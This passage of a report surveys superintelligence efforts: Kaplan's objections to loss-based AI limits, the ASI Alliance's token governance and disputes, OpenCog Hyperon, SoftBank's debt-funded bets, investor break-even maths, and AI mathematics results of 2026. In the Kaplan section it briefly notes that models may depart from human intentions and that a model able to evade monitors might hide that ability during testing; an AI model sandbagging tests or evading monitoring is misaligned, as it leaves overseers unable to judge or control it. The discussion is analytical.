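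### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that nobody should allow recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises the drawbacks with his figures.

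The first objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's own data supports this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more useful.

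Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by adjusting the training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Companies normally try to inflate their scores, but a limit would reward them for looking less capable. Davidmanheim accepts that companies could easily sabotage the score but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

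The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a badly designed limit could make the next generation of models more dangerous.

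Kaplan and Pachocki both have a commercial interest here, since each company would prefer a measure that suits its own methods. But Kaplan's first objection rests on figures that anyone can assess, and their positions are fairly close. Pachocki had already written that the limits should use perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to add a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks monitoring and AI's share of the work deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

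These additions would catch more, but they are harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability in a test. Research speed is hard to measure even for the company doing the research, as OpenAI's count of code and experiments shows.

None of these measures would stop companies from finding better training methods while they waited at a limit. If a company learned during a one-year pause to train equally good models with a quarter of the computing power, its existing chips would then do the work of four times as many. It could jump well past the limit in a single training run. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, considers this a reason to restrict AI research itself and prefers caps on computing power. Restrictions on AI research would apply to the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

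## The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance: a federation funded by crypto tokens

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance aims to build a superintelligence that no single company owns. Three organisations that combine AI with blockchains announced it in March 2024. SingularityNET, which Ben Goertzel founded, runs a marketplace for AI programs, Fetch.ai provides software agents, and Ocean Protocol runs a data exchange. CUDOS, which rents out computing power, joined later that year, and Ocean left in October 2025. The members fund themselves with a shared crypto token, whose price is now 96 per cent below its peak.

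### The argument for shared ownership

In *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), the founders argued that the benefits of superintelligence were so great that they "should not be controlled by the few". They also warned that dominant AI companies could lock in their customers, build particular biases into their systems and cut off users they disliked. The alliance would offer an alternative and use the size of its token to obtain chips and energy. According to *Three-Body Problem* (2024), an analysis of the merger by the law firm Mayer Brown, the founders define superintelligence as AI "smarter than the smartest human". This standard is easier to meet than Bostrom's, because even a slightly smarter system would meet it.

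Zuckerberg also warns against concentrated power, but Meta keeps its best model closed, so the alliance reasonably argues that shared ownership is worth more than a company's promise to share. Tokens are a doubtful way of sharing ownership, because anyone can buy them and a vote of token holders therefore favours whoever has the most money. Decentralisation also makes a dangerous system harder to stop, because nobody has the power to switch off the network or, like OpenAI's safety committee, to block a release.

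### Who employs people and who holds the money

The alliance resembles a joint venture whose partners merged their tokens but kept almost everything else separate. Its central body is a Singapore company, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd. Goertzel is chief executive, and Humayun Sheikh, the founder of Fetch.ai, is chairman. The alliance's official list of leaders, *Leadership and Governance*, still included Ocean's representatives, Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy, in May 2026, seven months after Ocean left.

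| Body | Staff and money | Who can direct it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch.ai and SingularityNET | Each has its own team and its own treasury | Its own leaders |
| Superintelligence Alliance Ltd | A few executives of its own; it coordinates the shared token | Directors appointed by the members |
| SingularityNET's related companies | Separate businesses, some with their own tokens | Their own managers, with SingularityNET choosing some of them |
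| Token holders | They own tokens but no part of the organisations above | They vote on a short list of major decisions |

Related companies include NuNet and Cogito, which have their own tokens, and Singularity Compute, an AI infrastructure business. In September 2025, SingularityNET appointed Joe Honan to run Singularity Compute, according to IT Brief's *Ocean Protocol stories*. Buying the alliance's token does not give the buyer a stake in these companies.

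Under the original rules, admitting a member, creating more tokens or changing the council's constitution needed approval from two-thirds of the council and a majority of voting token holders. Each founding organisation then had to ratify the decision. Mayer Brown pointed out that nobody had explained how the organisations would consult their own supporters once their separate tokens had disappeared. Even for the merger itself, they had followed different procedures. Fetch.ai held three votes, SingularityNET required a supermajority, and Ocean joined without asking its token holders.

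Holders who kept their tokens on an exchange could not vote on admitting CUDOS, according to ASI Alliance's *ASI Governance Proposal* (2024). In its announcement, Fetch.ai had counted 225,000 wallets and "several hundred thousand more" holders who used exchanges. The rule may therefore have excluded more than half of all holders unless they moved their tokens first.

### How a token raises money

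A token is an entry in a record that many computers keep jointly. Suppose a project writes a program that creates a billion tokens. The project sells 100 million to the public at 10 cents each, raising $10 million, and keeps the other 900 million as its treasury. Some buyers want to spend the tokens on the project's services, and others hope to resell them at a profit.

The project gets nothing when buyers trade tokens with one another. If the price reaches $1, its treasury is worth $900 million on paper, but to pay for salaries and chips from it, the project has to sell tokens, which tends to push the price down. The project has raised money without giving up shares or promising to repay anyone, but its budget shrinks whenever buyers lose interest, even if the research is going well.

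### What 1,000 old tokens became

The founders fixed the rates for exchanging SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN for Fetch.ai's token, FET, based on the three tokens' values on 25 March 2024. They planned to create 867 million new FET for AGIX holders and 611 million for OCEAN holders, bringing the total supply to 2.63 billion. CUDOS holders later got a similar exchange, less a 5 per cent fee.

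| 1,000 units of | FET per unit | FET received | Value at end of May 2024 price | Value on 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FET | 1 | 1,000 | $2,280 | $125 |
| AGIX | 0.433350 | 433.35 | $988 | $54 |
| OCEAN | 0.433226 | 433.23 | $988 | $54 |
| CUDOS | 1/118.344 | 8.45 | Not yet a member | $1.06 |

The token swap began on 1 July 2024, according to ASI Alliance's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*. The merger terms that ASI Alliance (2024) published in May, five weeks earlier, valued all 2.63 billion tokens at $6 billion, or about $2.28 each. In March, the founders had put the total value at $7.5 billion. They meant to rename the token ASI, but it still trades as FET.

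FET's highest price was $3.45. On 27 November 2026 it stood at $0.1251, giving the tokens in circulation a market value of $289.6 million, according to InsideBitcoins' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Price, Chart & Market Cap*. Counting every token issued, as the alliance did in 2024, gives about $339 million, 94 per cent less than the $6 billion of that year. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 averages more than that per day. Most of the $339 million belongs to token holders, not the alliance.

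### A token holder's rights and a shareholder's

A shareholder owns part of a company. Shareholders normally receive a share of any dividends, have a claim on whatever is left if the company closes, vote on its directors and can sue them for breaking their legal duties. A FET holder can pay for services with the token, vote on the listed decisions and sell the token. Mayer Brown notes that council members have no fiduciary duty to token holders, which means they are not legally obliged to put the holders' interests first. Holders are also unlikely to have a right to see the organisations' records.

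If SingularityNET earned a fortune from building a superintelligence, FET holders would gain only if demand for FET rose as a result. Meta's ordinary shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg either, but they own a share of the profits and can read audited accounts. Token holders' one clear advantage is that they can sell at any hour, whereas an investor in SSI may wait years for a buyer.

### Ocean Protocol's exit

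Ocean withdrew its directors and resigned from the alliance on 9 October 2025. It wanted independent control of its token's economics, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Forkast reports that Ocean also complained of pressure from Fetch.ai over converting tokens.

The founders had promised OCEAN holders that they could exchange their tokens at the fixed rate even ten years later. In ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the remaining directors suspended the exchange, citing an apparent breach of contract by Ocean. Holders had not yet claimed 110 million FET, equivalent to about 254 million OCEAN. The directors also took legal advice on letting the community decide whether to destroy those tokens. The exchange was still suspended according to the latest official statement that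 Coin Bureau could cite in September 2026.

The larger dispute is about roughly 700 million OCEAN tokens that Ocean had set aside to reward contributors. Most were in wallets associated with OceanDAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), or group whose members vote on how to manage shared funds. In June 2025 OceanDAO's assets went to Ocean Expeditions, a Cayman Islands company with Pon as its sole director. The company then exchanged 661 million OCEAN for 286 million FET.

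A Fetch.ai company and three token holders brought a class action in New York on 4 November 2025. They allege that Ocean and its founders misled people about OceanDAO's independence and sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the tokens in circulation, which drove down the price. Their claims include fraud and breach of contract, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*. In *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, the ASI Alliance asks who chose the people holding OceanDAO's keys and when the community voted for the sales.

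Ocean says its foundation does not control OceanDAO. Its lawyer told CryptoSlate that the suit "seems designed for consumption on social media". Pon blamed FET's fall on the wider market and accused Fetch.ai and SingularityNET of selling large amounts themselves, according to CryptoRank.

The price history partly supports each side. Bubblemaps, a firm that traces blockchain payments, valued the 286 million FET at $191 million, according to Unchained, or about 67 cents each. If that valuation dates from the exchange, FET had already lost four-fifths of its peak value before Ocean Expeditions could sell any. But the price fell to about 26 cents over the months of the alleged sales, and it has halved again since.

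The accounts of the money are harder to reconcile. Bubblemaps traced nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, to the exchange Binance or a private trading firm. Ocean says that Ocean Expeditions raised $22.4 million, which would take the sale of only 86 million tokens at 26 cents each. The company may not have sold most of the 270 million, since a transfer to an exchange does not prove a sale, or the $22.4 million figure may be incomplete.

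The case has no reported outcome. In February 2026 Ocean's founders asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that a New York court has no jurisdiction over defendants based in Germany and Romania, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025). A dismissal on that ground would not decide whether the sales were proper.

### Stolen keys

Over the weekend of 19–20 September 2026, a thief used keys from the alliance's network to drain 8.7 million FET from Fetch.ai's bridge, the software that moves tokens between blockchains. According to *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026), the thief also created 900 million AGIX and large amounts of several related tokens. The thief made about $2.25 million, far less than the new tokens' nominal value. Half a billion of Cogito's tokens sold for $30 because there were hardly any buyers.

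Bitquery, a blockchain data firm, warned afterwards that most of the signing keys had not changed. If a few stolen keys are enough to create 900 million tokens, control of the system rests with whoever holds them. The alliance would need to fix this before anyone could trust a similar network with a superintelligence.

### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel's technical approach is based on OpenCog Hyperon, a redesign of the OpenCog software that the Singularity Institute helped start in 2008. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) predicts that human-level AGI will "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", among which it counts today's language models and any system centred on them. It proposes having several methods of learning and reasoning work on one shared store of knowledge.

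That store, the Atomspace, is a knowledge graph, which is a network of items joined by links. For example, "is a kind of" can link "cat" to "animal". Unlike links in a simple graph, these links can join more than two items or point to other links. The system can therefore record both that a cat is ill and that Anna doubts it.

Programmers work with the graph in a language called MeTTa. A MeTTa program looks for patterns in the graph and applies rules to whatever matches. If the graph contains "Tom is Bob's parent", a query for "Tom is x's parent" returns Bob, and a rule can define a grandparent as a parent's parent. The rules are also entries in the graph, so a program can find and rewrite other programs or itself, an ability Yudkowsky also wanted in his seed AI.

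Hyperon's logic has to cope with uncertain knowledge. One of its methods, probabilistic logic networks, gives each statement a probability and a measure of how much evidence supports it. To get from A to C by way of B, it can use this rule:

P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given B) + P(not B given A) × P(C given not B)

Suppose 80 per cent of the animals in a wood are birds, and that 90 per cent of birds and 15 per cent of other animals can fly. The rule gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75, so about three-quarters of the wood's animals can fly. This assumes that the wood's birds are typical of birds in general, so the answer is badly wrong if they are mostly ostriches.

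Learning supplies the statements that the logic uses. A neural network might extract claims from a thousand papers on ageing and add them to the graph. The logic could combine claims from different papers into a hypothesis, and a learning program could then search patient data for patterns that support it. The result would go back into the graph and guide the next search. Goertzel calls this mutual help "cognitive synergy".

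This approach is attractive because people can trace each logical step, and the system can learn a new fact without retraining. But a neural network that misreads a paper gives the logic a false premise. The number of possible inferences also grows very quickly, since 10,000 statements form about 100 million ordered pairs and each useful conclusion adds another statement. Hyperon therefore has to choose well which inferences to try, and the ability to do that is a large part of the intelligence its designers are trying to build.

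Language models have advanced much further since 2023 than the designers' argument would suggest. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. This does not show that language models will be enough for everything. Some of the best mathematical systems pair a neural network with a formal proof checker, which supports the general idea of combining learning with logic. It is weaker support for Hyperon in particular, because these systems do not use an Atomspace.

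The alliance also wants to use MeTTa for programs on its own blockchain, ASI:Chain. In July 2026, Forkast described the chain as still a test network for developers, so it was not ready for serious AI work.

### Goertzel's dates

Goertzel was predicting human-level AI long before the alliance existed. He called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". No singularity had occurred by 2016, though he could say that nobody had tried hard enough to meet the condition in the title. In early 2024, shortly before the alliance's launch, he said that human-level AGI could plausibly arrive in three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032, with superintelligence perhaps soon after.

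Hyperon has a published design and open code, so outsiders can see more of its method than of SSI's. But these are weak evidence for Goertzel's forecast of when AGI will arrive, because a sensible design can still fail to scale. A good result on a test also used for language models would be more persuasive, especially if Hyperon needed much less data or kept what it learned from one task to the next. Goertzel could also be right about the date but wrong about the method, if a company reaches AGI in 2027 with a system built around a language model.

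### Selling shares to the public

Small AI projects can also raise money from the public by selling shares online. American crowdfunding rules let a company raise up to $5 million a year this way if it files information about its finances and plans with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Buyers get legal rights and documents they can check, so they are better protected than FET holders, although shares in a tiny company are hard to resell. The main limit is the amount a project can raise. At the rate Reflection pays SpaceX, $5 million rents a frontier-scale cluster for about a day, so a crowdfunded project could afford to test an idea on small models but not to train a leading one.

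## SoftBank and the investors: why a distant aim attracts money

SoftBank Group, a Japanese company that mainly owns parts of other businesses, has agreed to invest $64.6 billion in OpenAI alone. SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, wants the company to bring about superintelligence and is borrowing heavily to do so.

### Son's aim and his dates

Son told shareholders in June 2024 that he thought he was "born to realize ASI". He expects ASI to be 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person alive, according to Fortune (2024), but nobody knows how to measure intelligence in multiples of a person. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) wrote only that ASI would "far surpass human intelligence" and should be guided by wisdom, and he gave no test for intelligence or wisdom.

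In its 2025 annual report, SoftBank Group said it expected AGI within a few years and ASI within ten, by about 2035. Son, who was 68 when he wrote the 2026 letter, now describes bringing ASI to life as the challenge of his 70s, which run from 2027 to 2037.

He wants SoftBank to become the leading "platform provider" for superintelligence, supplying what other companies' systems run on, and does not plan for it to train the superintelligence itself. In June 2025 he compared this role to those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which benefit from a "winner takes all" market, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025). SoftBank counts as a superintelligence project because it calls realising ASI its mission, but its role is closer to that of an infrastructure owner and shareholder.

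Son's most precise target is for SoftBank's net asset value, the value of its holdings minus its debts, to reach ¥1 quadrillion in 2042. It stood at ¥74 trillion in June 2026, so it would have to grow by about 18 per cent a year, compared with about 22 per cent a year over the previous 16 years. Someone who expected no superintelligence could have set the same target by assuming that SoftBank's growth would slow slightly.

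### The four corners

Son compares his strategy to the board game Othello, in which a player who takes the four corners can quickly turn the game around. His corners are AI models, chips, data centres with their power supply, and robots.

| Corner | What SoftBank owns or plans | Price, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Shares in OpenAI | $64.6 billion |
| Chips | Arm, which designs processors, and Ampere, an American chip designer | $6.5 billion for Ampere |
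| Data centres and power | A site in Ohio with 10 gigawatts of computing and 10 of generation; 5 gigawatts in France; DigitalBridge, an infrastructure investor | $3.1 billion for DigitalBridge |
| Robots | The robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB | $5.4 billion |

The price for Ampere comes from AllMind's *SoftBank aims to become leading 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider*, a machine-written summary. SoftBank expected to complete its purchases of DigitalBridge and ABB's robotics business by the end of 2026. It has not yet built the Ohio site, which alone would have more than five times the computing capacity OpenAI ran in 2025.

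SoftBank's hold on OpenAI, its most expensive investment, is much weaker than a player's hold on a corner in Othello, which can't be taken back. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors, so SoftBank can't decide what OpenAI builds or when. OpenAI can also lose customers to other developers. Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026) notes that OpenAI already faces cheaper Chinese rivals with comparable performance.

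### How SoftBank pays for them

SoftBank invested $44.0 billion in the year to March 2026. To fund this, it took out $15.0 billion of bridge loans, which are short-term loans that the borrower plans to replace with longer ones, and raised another $49.6 billion by selling holdings and issuing bonds, according to chief financial officer Yoshimitsu Goto in SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*. It sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to invest part of the proceeds in OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

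In March 2026 SoftBank arranged another bridge loan of up to $40 billion, due a year later. It drew $20 billion of this for the first two instalments of its latest $30 billion investment in OpenAI, and planned to draw another $10 billion in October for the last one. Goto wants to replace the bridge loan mostly with loans secured on shares, because selling them would mean giving up any future rise in their price. SoftBank had already raised the limit on a loan secured on its Arm shares from $13.5 billion to $20 billion, according to Analytics Insight's *SoftBank Returns to Profit in Q4 as OpenAI Valuation Boosts Investment Gains*. Such loans are risky because lenders can usually demand more collateral or early repayment when the shares fall, which is when the borrower can least afford it.

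SoftBank measures its debt by its loan-to-value ratio:

loan-to-value = net debt ÷ value of holdings

The ratio was 17.0 per cent on 31 March 2026. SoftBank's policy is to keep it below 25 per cent in normal times and below 35 per cent in an emergency. If the debt stayed the same, the holdings could lose 32 per cent of their value before the ratio reached the lower limit, and 51 per cent before it reached the upper one. But the debt has changed, and on the March figures, borrowing the whole $30 billion for OpenAI would alone have raised the ratio to about 24.5 per cent.

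Rising share prices then gave SoftBank more room to borrow. Its net asset value rose from ¥40.1 trillion in March to ¥74 trillion on 23 June, in a calculation that updated only the exchange rate and the share prices of four listed companies, including Arm. That value could fall just as quickly. The ratio also leaves out most of the planned borrowing for data centres, because SoftBank intends to use loans that lenders can recover only from the project.

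In July the rating agency S&P raised its outlook for SoftBank from negative to stable and kept the rating at BB+, according to Eastmoney's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). BB+ is the highest grade of "junk", debt with a substantial risk of default. In September SoftBank sold $11.1 billion of junk bonds, the largest such sale by any company. Investors became more nervous in October, when the bonds of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, fell to distressed prices. The cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default rose to its highest in nearly four years, and by 22 October SoftBank's shares had lost half their value since June.

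SoftBank's profits also depend on OpenAI. In the year to March 2026, OpenAI accounted for ¥6.7 trillion of SoftBank's ¥7.3 trillion investment profit, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group's FY 2025 Net Profit Hits Japan Record* (2026). Nearly all of that is a paper gain, which arises when new investors pay more for OpenAI's shares than SoftBank did. SoftBank itself bought shares in OpenAI's 2026 round, but so did Amazon and Nvidia.

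SoftBank made a net loss of ¥1.115 trillion, or $7.02 billion, in the three months to September. The loss included $3.7 billion on power equipment for American data centres, after SoftBank changed its plans. Goto said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026).

### What chance of success an investor needs

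An investor can reasonably buy shares in a project that will probably fail if success would be worth enough. The calculation below uses SSI's $32 billion valuation, and all the other numbers are illustrative.

1. A 1 per cent stake costs $320 million.
2. If SSI succeeds, it will be worth $2 trillion in ten years. Several technology companies are already worth more than that.
3. SSI will have to sell more shares before then, which halves the investor's stake to 0.5 per cent. In a success, the stake is therefore worth $10 billion.
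4. If SSI fails, the stake is worth nothing.

The investor breaks even on average if the chance of success is $320 million divided by $10 billion, or 3.2 per cent. But investors expect a return for locking up money for ten years. One who wants 20 per cent a year needs the $320 million to grow about 6.2 times, to $1.98 billion, which requires a 19.8 per cent chance of success.

| Assumptions | Chance of success needed |
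|---|---|
| Investor only wants the money back | 3.2% |
| Investor wants 20% a year for ten years | 19.8% |
| As above, but a failed SSI sells for $10 billion | 19.4% |
| 20% a year, with success worth $20 trillion | 2.0% |
| 20% a year, but bought at SSI's 2024 valuation of $5 billion | 3.1% |

The $10 billion sale makes little difference because the investor's 0.5% share would be only $50 million. A right to be repaid first might not add much either. Halving the stake by issuing shares at a valuation of $32 billion or more would raise at least $32 billion, and the new shareholders would probably have similar rights to the same $10 billion.

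The value of success matters far more, and it is also the least known number. A company that controlled a superintelligence might be worth $20 trillion. It might also be worth very little to its shareholders if governments took over the superintelligence, competitors copied it or its makers lost control of it.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Suppliers that use vendor financing need a lower chance of success, because their customers spend part of the money on the suppliers' goods. Suppose a chip maker invests $5 billion in a start-up, which spends $4 billion of it on chips that cost $1 billion to make. The chip maker has spent $2 billion overall for $5 billion of shares, in effect a 60 per cent discount. In the example above, it would therefore need a chance of success of about 8 per cent instead of 20.

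This holds only if the chip maker could not have sold the chips to anyone else. When chips are scarce, another buyer would have paid the $4 billion, so the discount disappears. Nvidia may still prefer many customers, since some of its largest also design their own chips.

Nvidia's investment in SSI is circular in this way. Ineffable's funding is too, but it involves one more company. Google also invested, according to FutureSearch, and its cloud will host Ineffable's Nvidia chips. Google is also the founding investor and cloud supplier of Discovery Loop, a company the engineer Jeff Dean started in August 2026 to automate research. OpenAI has similar but much larger arrangements with Microsoft and Amazon.

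There is nothing improper about a chip supplier investing in its customers if everyone knows about it, and a start-up that needs chips may get better terms than it would from a bank. But the supplier's sales then look like independent demand for AI, even though the supplier has paid for part of that demand itself. If investors lose interest, the supplier's sales and the value of its shares in its customers will fall together.

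### What a famous team is worth

Another reason to invest is that a large company may buy the start-up for its staff, even if the research fails. Meta tried to buy SSI, and Nvidia discussed buying Reflection or hiring its people. SSI's $32 billion valuation is about $640 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. Meta reportedly offered individual researchers up to $100 million. At that maximum, hiring all 50 would cost $5 billion, so paying $10 billion for a failed SSI would be high but not absurd.

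A quick sale of SSI at $10 billion would have doubled the money of investors who bought at a valuation of $5 billion, but those who bought at $32 billion would lose more than two-thirds of theirs. Meta hired Daniel Gross after failing to buy SSI, so a buyer can sometimes get the person it wants without paying the shareholders. FutureSearch could find only two people at SSI with publicly verifiable senior careers at one of the three biggest laboratories, so much of the price depends on Sutskever staying.

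### A rational bet on a small chance

The simplest explanation is that investors made a calculation like the one above and accepted the price. This explains the early rounds well, when a chance of about 3 per cent was enough, but to justify the later prices investors must believe success is more likely. Under the same assumptions, SSI needs a 20 per cent chance of success, Reflection 17 per cent, and Ineffable and Recursive Superintelligence about 3 per cent each. If only one company can win the $2 trillion, those chances add up to 43 per cent, leaving 57 per cent for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, every other developer and the possibility that nobody succeeds within ten years.

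That seems too optimistic, since only one of the four companies has released a model. But several might succeed in different fields, as Sutskever expects, or investors might be content with a smaller success. Ineffable would need to be worth only about $32 billion in ten years to return 20 per cent a year, if it sold no more shares. SSI reached that valuation in less than a year without releasing anything.

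Investors can also sell long before anyone knows whether the research has worked. If SSI's published valuations include the cash raised in each round, its first investors turned $1 billion into $6 billion on paper in seven months. That gain only required somebody else to pay more for the shares. Buying on that expectation is rational for each investor, but it makes a rising valuation poor evidence that superintelligence is getting closer.

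### A bet against early superintelligence

FutureSearch argues that people who back new laboratories, or "neolabs", are betting against superintelligence, whatever the companies promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more money, computing power and staff, and they want to automate AI research. If they manage it soon, their lead will grow too quickly for anyone to catch up. A new laboratory can succeed only if that does not happen, so its backers must expect today's language models to stop improving, or at least to improve much more slowly.

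FutureSearch supports this with forecasts of when six new laboratories will have a frontier model, which it defines as one of the five best.

| Start-up | Computing power, end of 2028 | First frontier model, middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.29 GW | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 GW | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
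| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines, and Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs. FutureSearch's separate page on SSI gives June 2030, ten months earlier than this comparison, so the estimates are rough. The gap in resources is clearer, as FutureSearch expects the best-funded of the six to have raised $12.5 billion by the end of 2028, about a tenth of what OpenAI raised in one round.

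FutureSearch concedes that the bet is "not illogical". It pays off if AI takes ten years or more to transform the economy, perhaps by a different method. This fits LeCun's company well, given his doubts about language models, but it fits SSI less well, because a backer of Sutskever's search for a better method of learning may be betting on superintelligence by another route. The backers of Discovery Loop and Recursive Superintelligence are paying for automated research, so presumably some of them believe in it.

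The argument also depends on FutureSearch's forecast that superhuman AI will arrive around 2031. By its middle estimates, three of the six start-ups would reach the frontier in 2031 or January 2032, at about the same time as the superhuman AI that is supposed to make them irrelevant. The argument is much stronger against the other three.

Buying shares in a company also does not show what the buyer expects to happen. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and SSI, and would gain if either succeeded. A venture fund may also prefer a small company because of its lower valuation. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, would have to be worth $5.3 trillion in ten years to return 20 per cent a year, even if it issued no more shares. SoftBank has bet on that growth with borrowed money, which makes it the clearest example of an investor betting on the leader instead of against it.

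### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) looks to the promises themselves to explain why a distant aim attracts money. It describes "deep hype" as the promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Nobody can check such a promise in the present, so it can go on attracting money for years, whereas ordinary hype promises results soon and fades when they do not arrive.

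On this account, vagueness helps a company to raise capital. Nobody has settled what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive or what it will be worth, so investors with different hopes can all invest in the same promise. The company can also change direction without admitting failure. A firm that promises a new kind of insulin has much less room to do so, because the drug either works or doesn't. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the stories that support such promises "sociotechnical fictions". They describe machines that do not exist, but people treat them almost as facts because they come from scientists and engineers. These stories are particularly useful to venture capitalists, whose business is to invest before there is any evidence of profit.

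Several of the projects fit this description. Son first described his goal as a machine 10,000 times smarter than anyone, then as one guided by wisdom, which is harder to test. Reflection stopped talking about superintelligence and then raised far more than before. The break-even calculation shows how the mechanism could work even on careful investors. If a company persuades them that success is worth $20 trillion instead of $2 trillion, the chance of success they need to break even falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and nobody can show that either valuation is wrong.

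OpenAI fits less well, because it earns about $2 billion a month from products that people use now and has published a dated target for its research assistant. Investors worried about Son's debts halved SoftBank's market value in under five months, even though his promise stayed the same. The record bond sale in September does not show belief in superintelligence, since bondholders get paid as long as SoftBank stays solvent.

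Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that deep hype serves a political programme that pushes aside democratic control of technology and justifies this by appealing to humanity's distant future. Some investors do talk that way. But the British government owns part of Ineffable, and MIRI, which is deeply concerned about humanity's long-term survival, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

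The larger difficulty is that true and false promises can attract money in the same way. Son says that people also called the early internet a passing trend, and that anyone who could travel back in time would buy shares in Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies all survived, but an investor at the time also had to choose among many that did not. SoftBank itself invested early in Alibaba, but also in WeWork, an office company that failed. The sociological account explains why investors may pay before there is evidence, but investors can't use it to predict which companies will succeed as Alibaba did.

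## The shared claims against the evidence: capability, self-improvement and dates

The value of a share in one of these projects depends on how likely the project is to succeed. Most of the projects are optimistic because they believe that AI is close to surpassing people, that it will soon speed up its own development, and that superintelligence will follow within years. Many also promise to build superintelligence safely. There is strong evidence that AI has superhuman ability in mathematics, but much less evidence in other fields. Companies have published very little evidence on whether AI is speeding up their research.

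### The mathematics of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can ever develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

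On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, which needs no outside force. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. A smooth formula estimates how many primes are below any number. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error is never much larger than the square root of that number. For example, there are nearly 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate could then be wrong by only about a million.

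Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs by the next day.

AI produced other important results in the months before. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, Alpöge announced in July that Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebra. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker form of Riemann's claim that allows a larger error in the formula.

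The best evidence that AI is nearing superhuman ability therefore comes largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic does not say it is building superintelligence. Their results make building superintelligence look more feasible for everyone, but give no reason to expect that SSI or Microsoft in particular will succeed.

### Breadth, reliability and physical work

Mathematical proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the Riemann proof far more seriously, as the result people had said in advance would warn of dangerously advanced AI. The proof is certainly evidence of great ability, but naming it in advance as a warning sign does not make it a good test of other abilities.

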